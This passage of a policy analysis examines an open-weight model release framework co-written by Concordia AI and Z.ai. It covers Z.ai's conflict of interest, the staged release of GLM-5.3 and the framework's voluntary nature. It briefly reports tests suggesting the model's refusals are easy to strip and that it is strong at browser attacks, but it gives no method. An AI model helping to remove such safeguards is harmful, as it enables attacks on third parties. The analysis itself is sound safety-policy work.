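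### A developer as co-author

Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights and would have to follow any strict rule. Its participation is valuable in that a company whose business depends on open models has endorsed, against its own interest, the claim that they need stricter thresholds than closed ones. Outsiders also commented on the text, including Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2026 paper on safeguards for open models.

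The conflict of interest shows in the choice of example. Concordia AI and Z.ai present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good illustration of their approach, and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's announcement of the delay, which can show what the company planned but not that it completed the evaluations.

GLM-5.3 would also have trouble reaching the green zone under the new rules, which require the risk to be acceptable after someone removes the model's refusals. Anthropic's tests suggest that the refusals are easy to remove and that the model rivals Mythos Preview at browser attacks. Z.ai could reply that defenders gained enough to make up for this, but it has not published a comparison of the benefits and risks.

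### Who would apply it

The framework is voluntary. Z.ai recommends steps to other developers but does not commit to following them itself, so the document does not clearly keep the promise the company made in Seoul. Concordia AI and Z.ai also do not settle who is responsible when a third party alters a published model and causes harm. Hosting sites, which would have to do much of the monitoring, would need rules and staff of their own.

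The developers who most need persuading have business reasons to resist. DeepSeek's founder has reportedly said that he will not keep a stronger model in-house than the one he publishes, but the yellow and red zones would sometimes require that. A company that obeyed the rules could also lose customers to one that did not. If a rival published a model as strong as one the company had held back, the marginal risk of publishing its own would fall sharply. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to consider marginal risk, but also to review periodically whether the total risk has grown too large. The cautious company could now publish if it considered only marginal risk, but the review might lead it to keep waiting and lose more customers.
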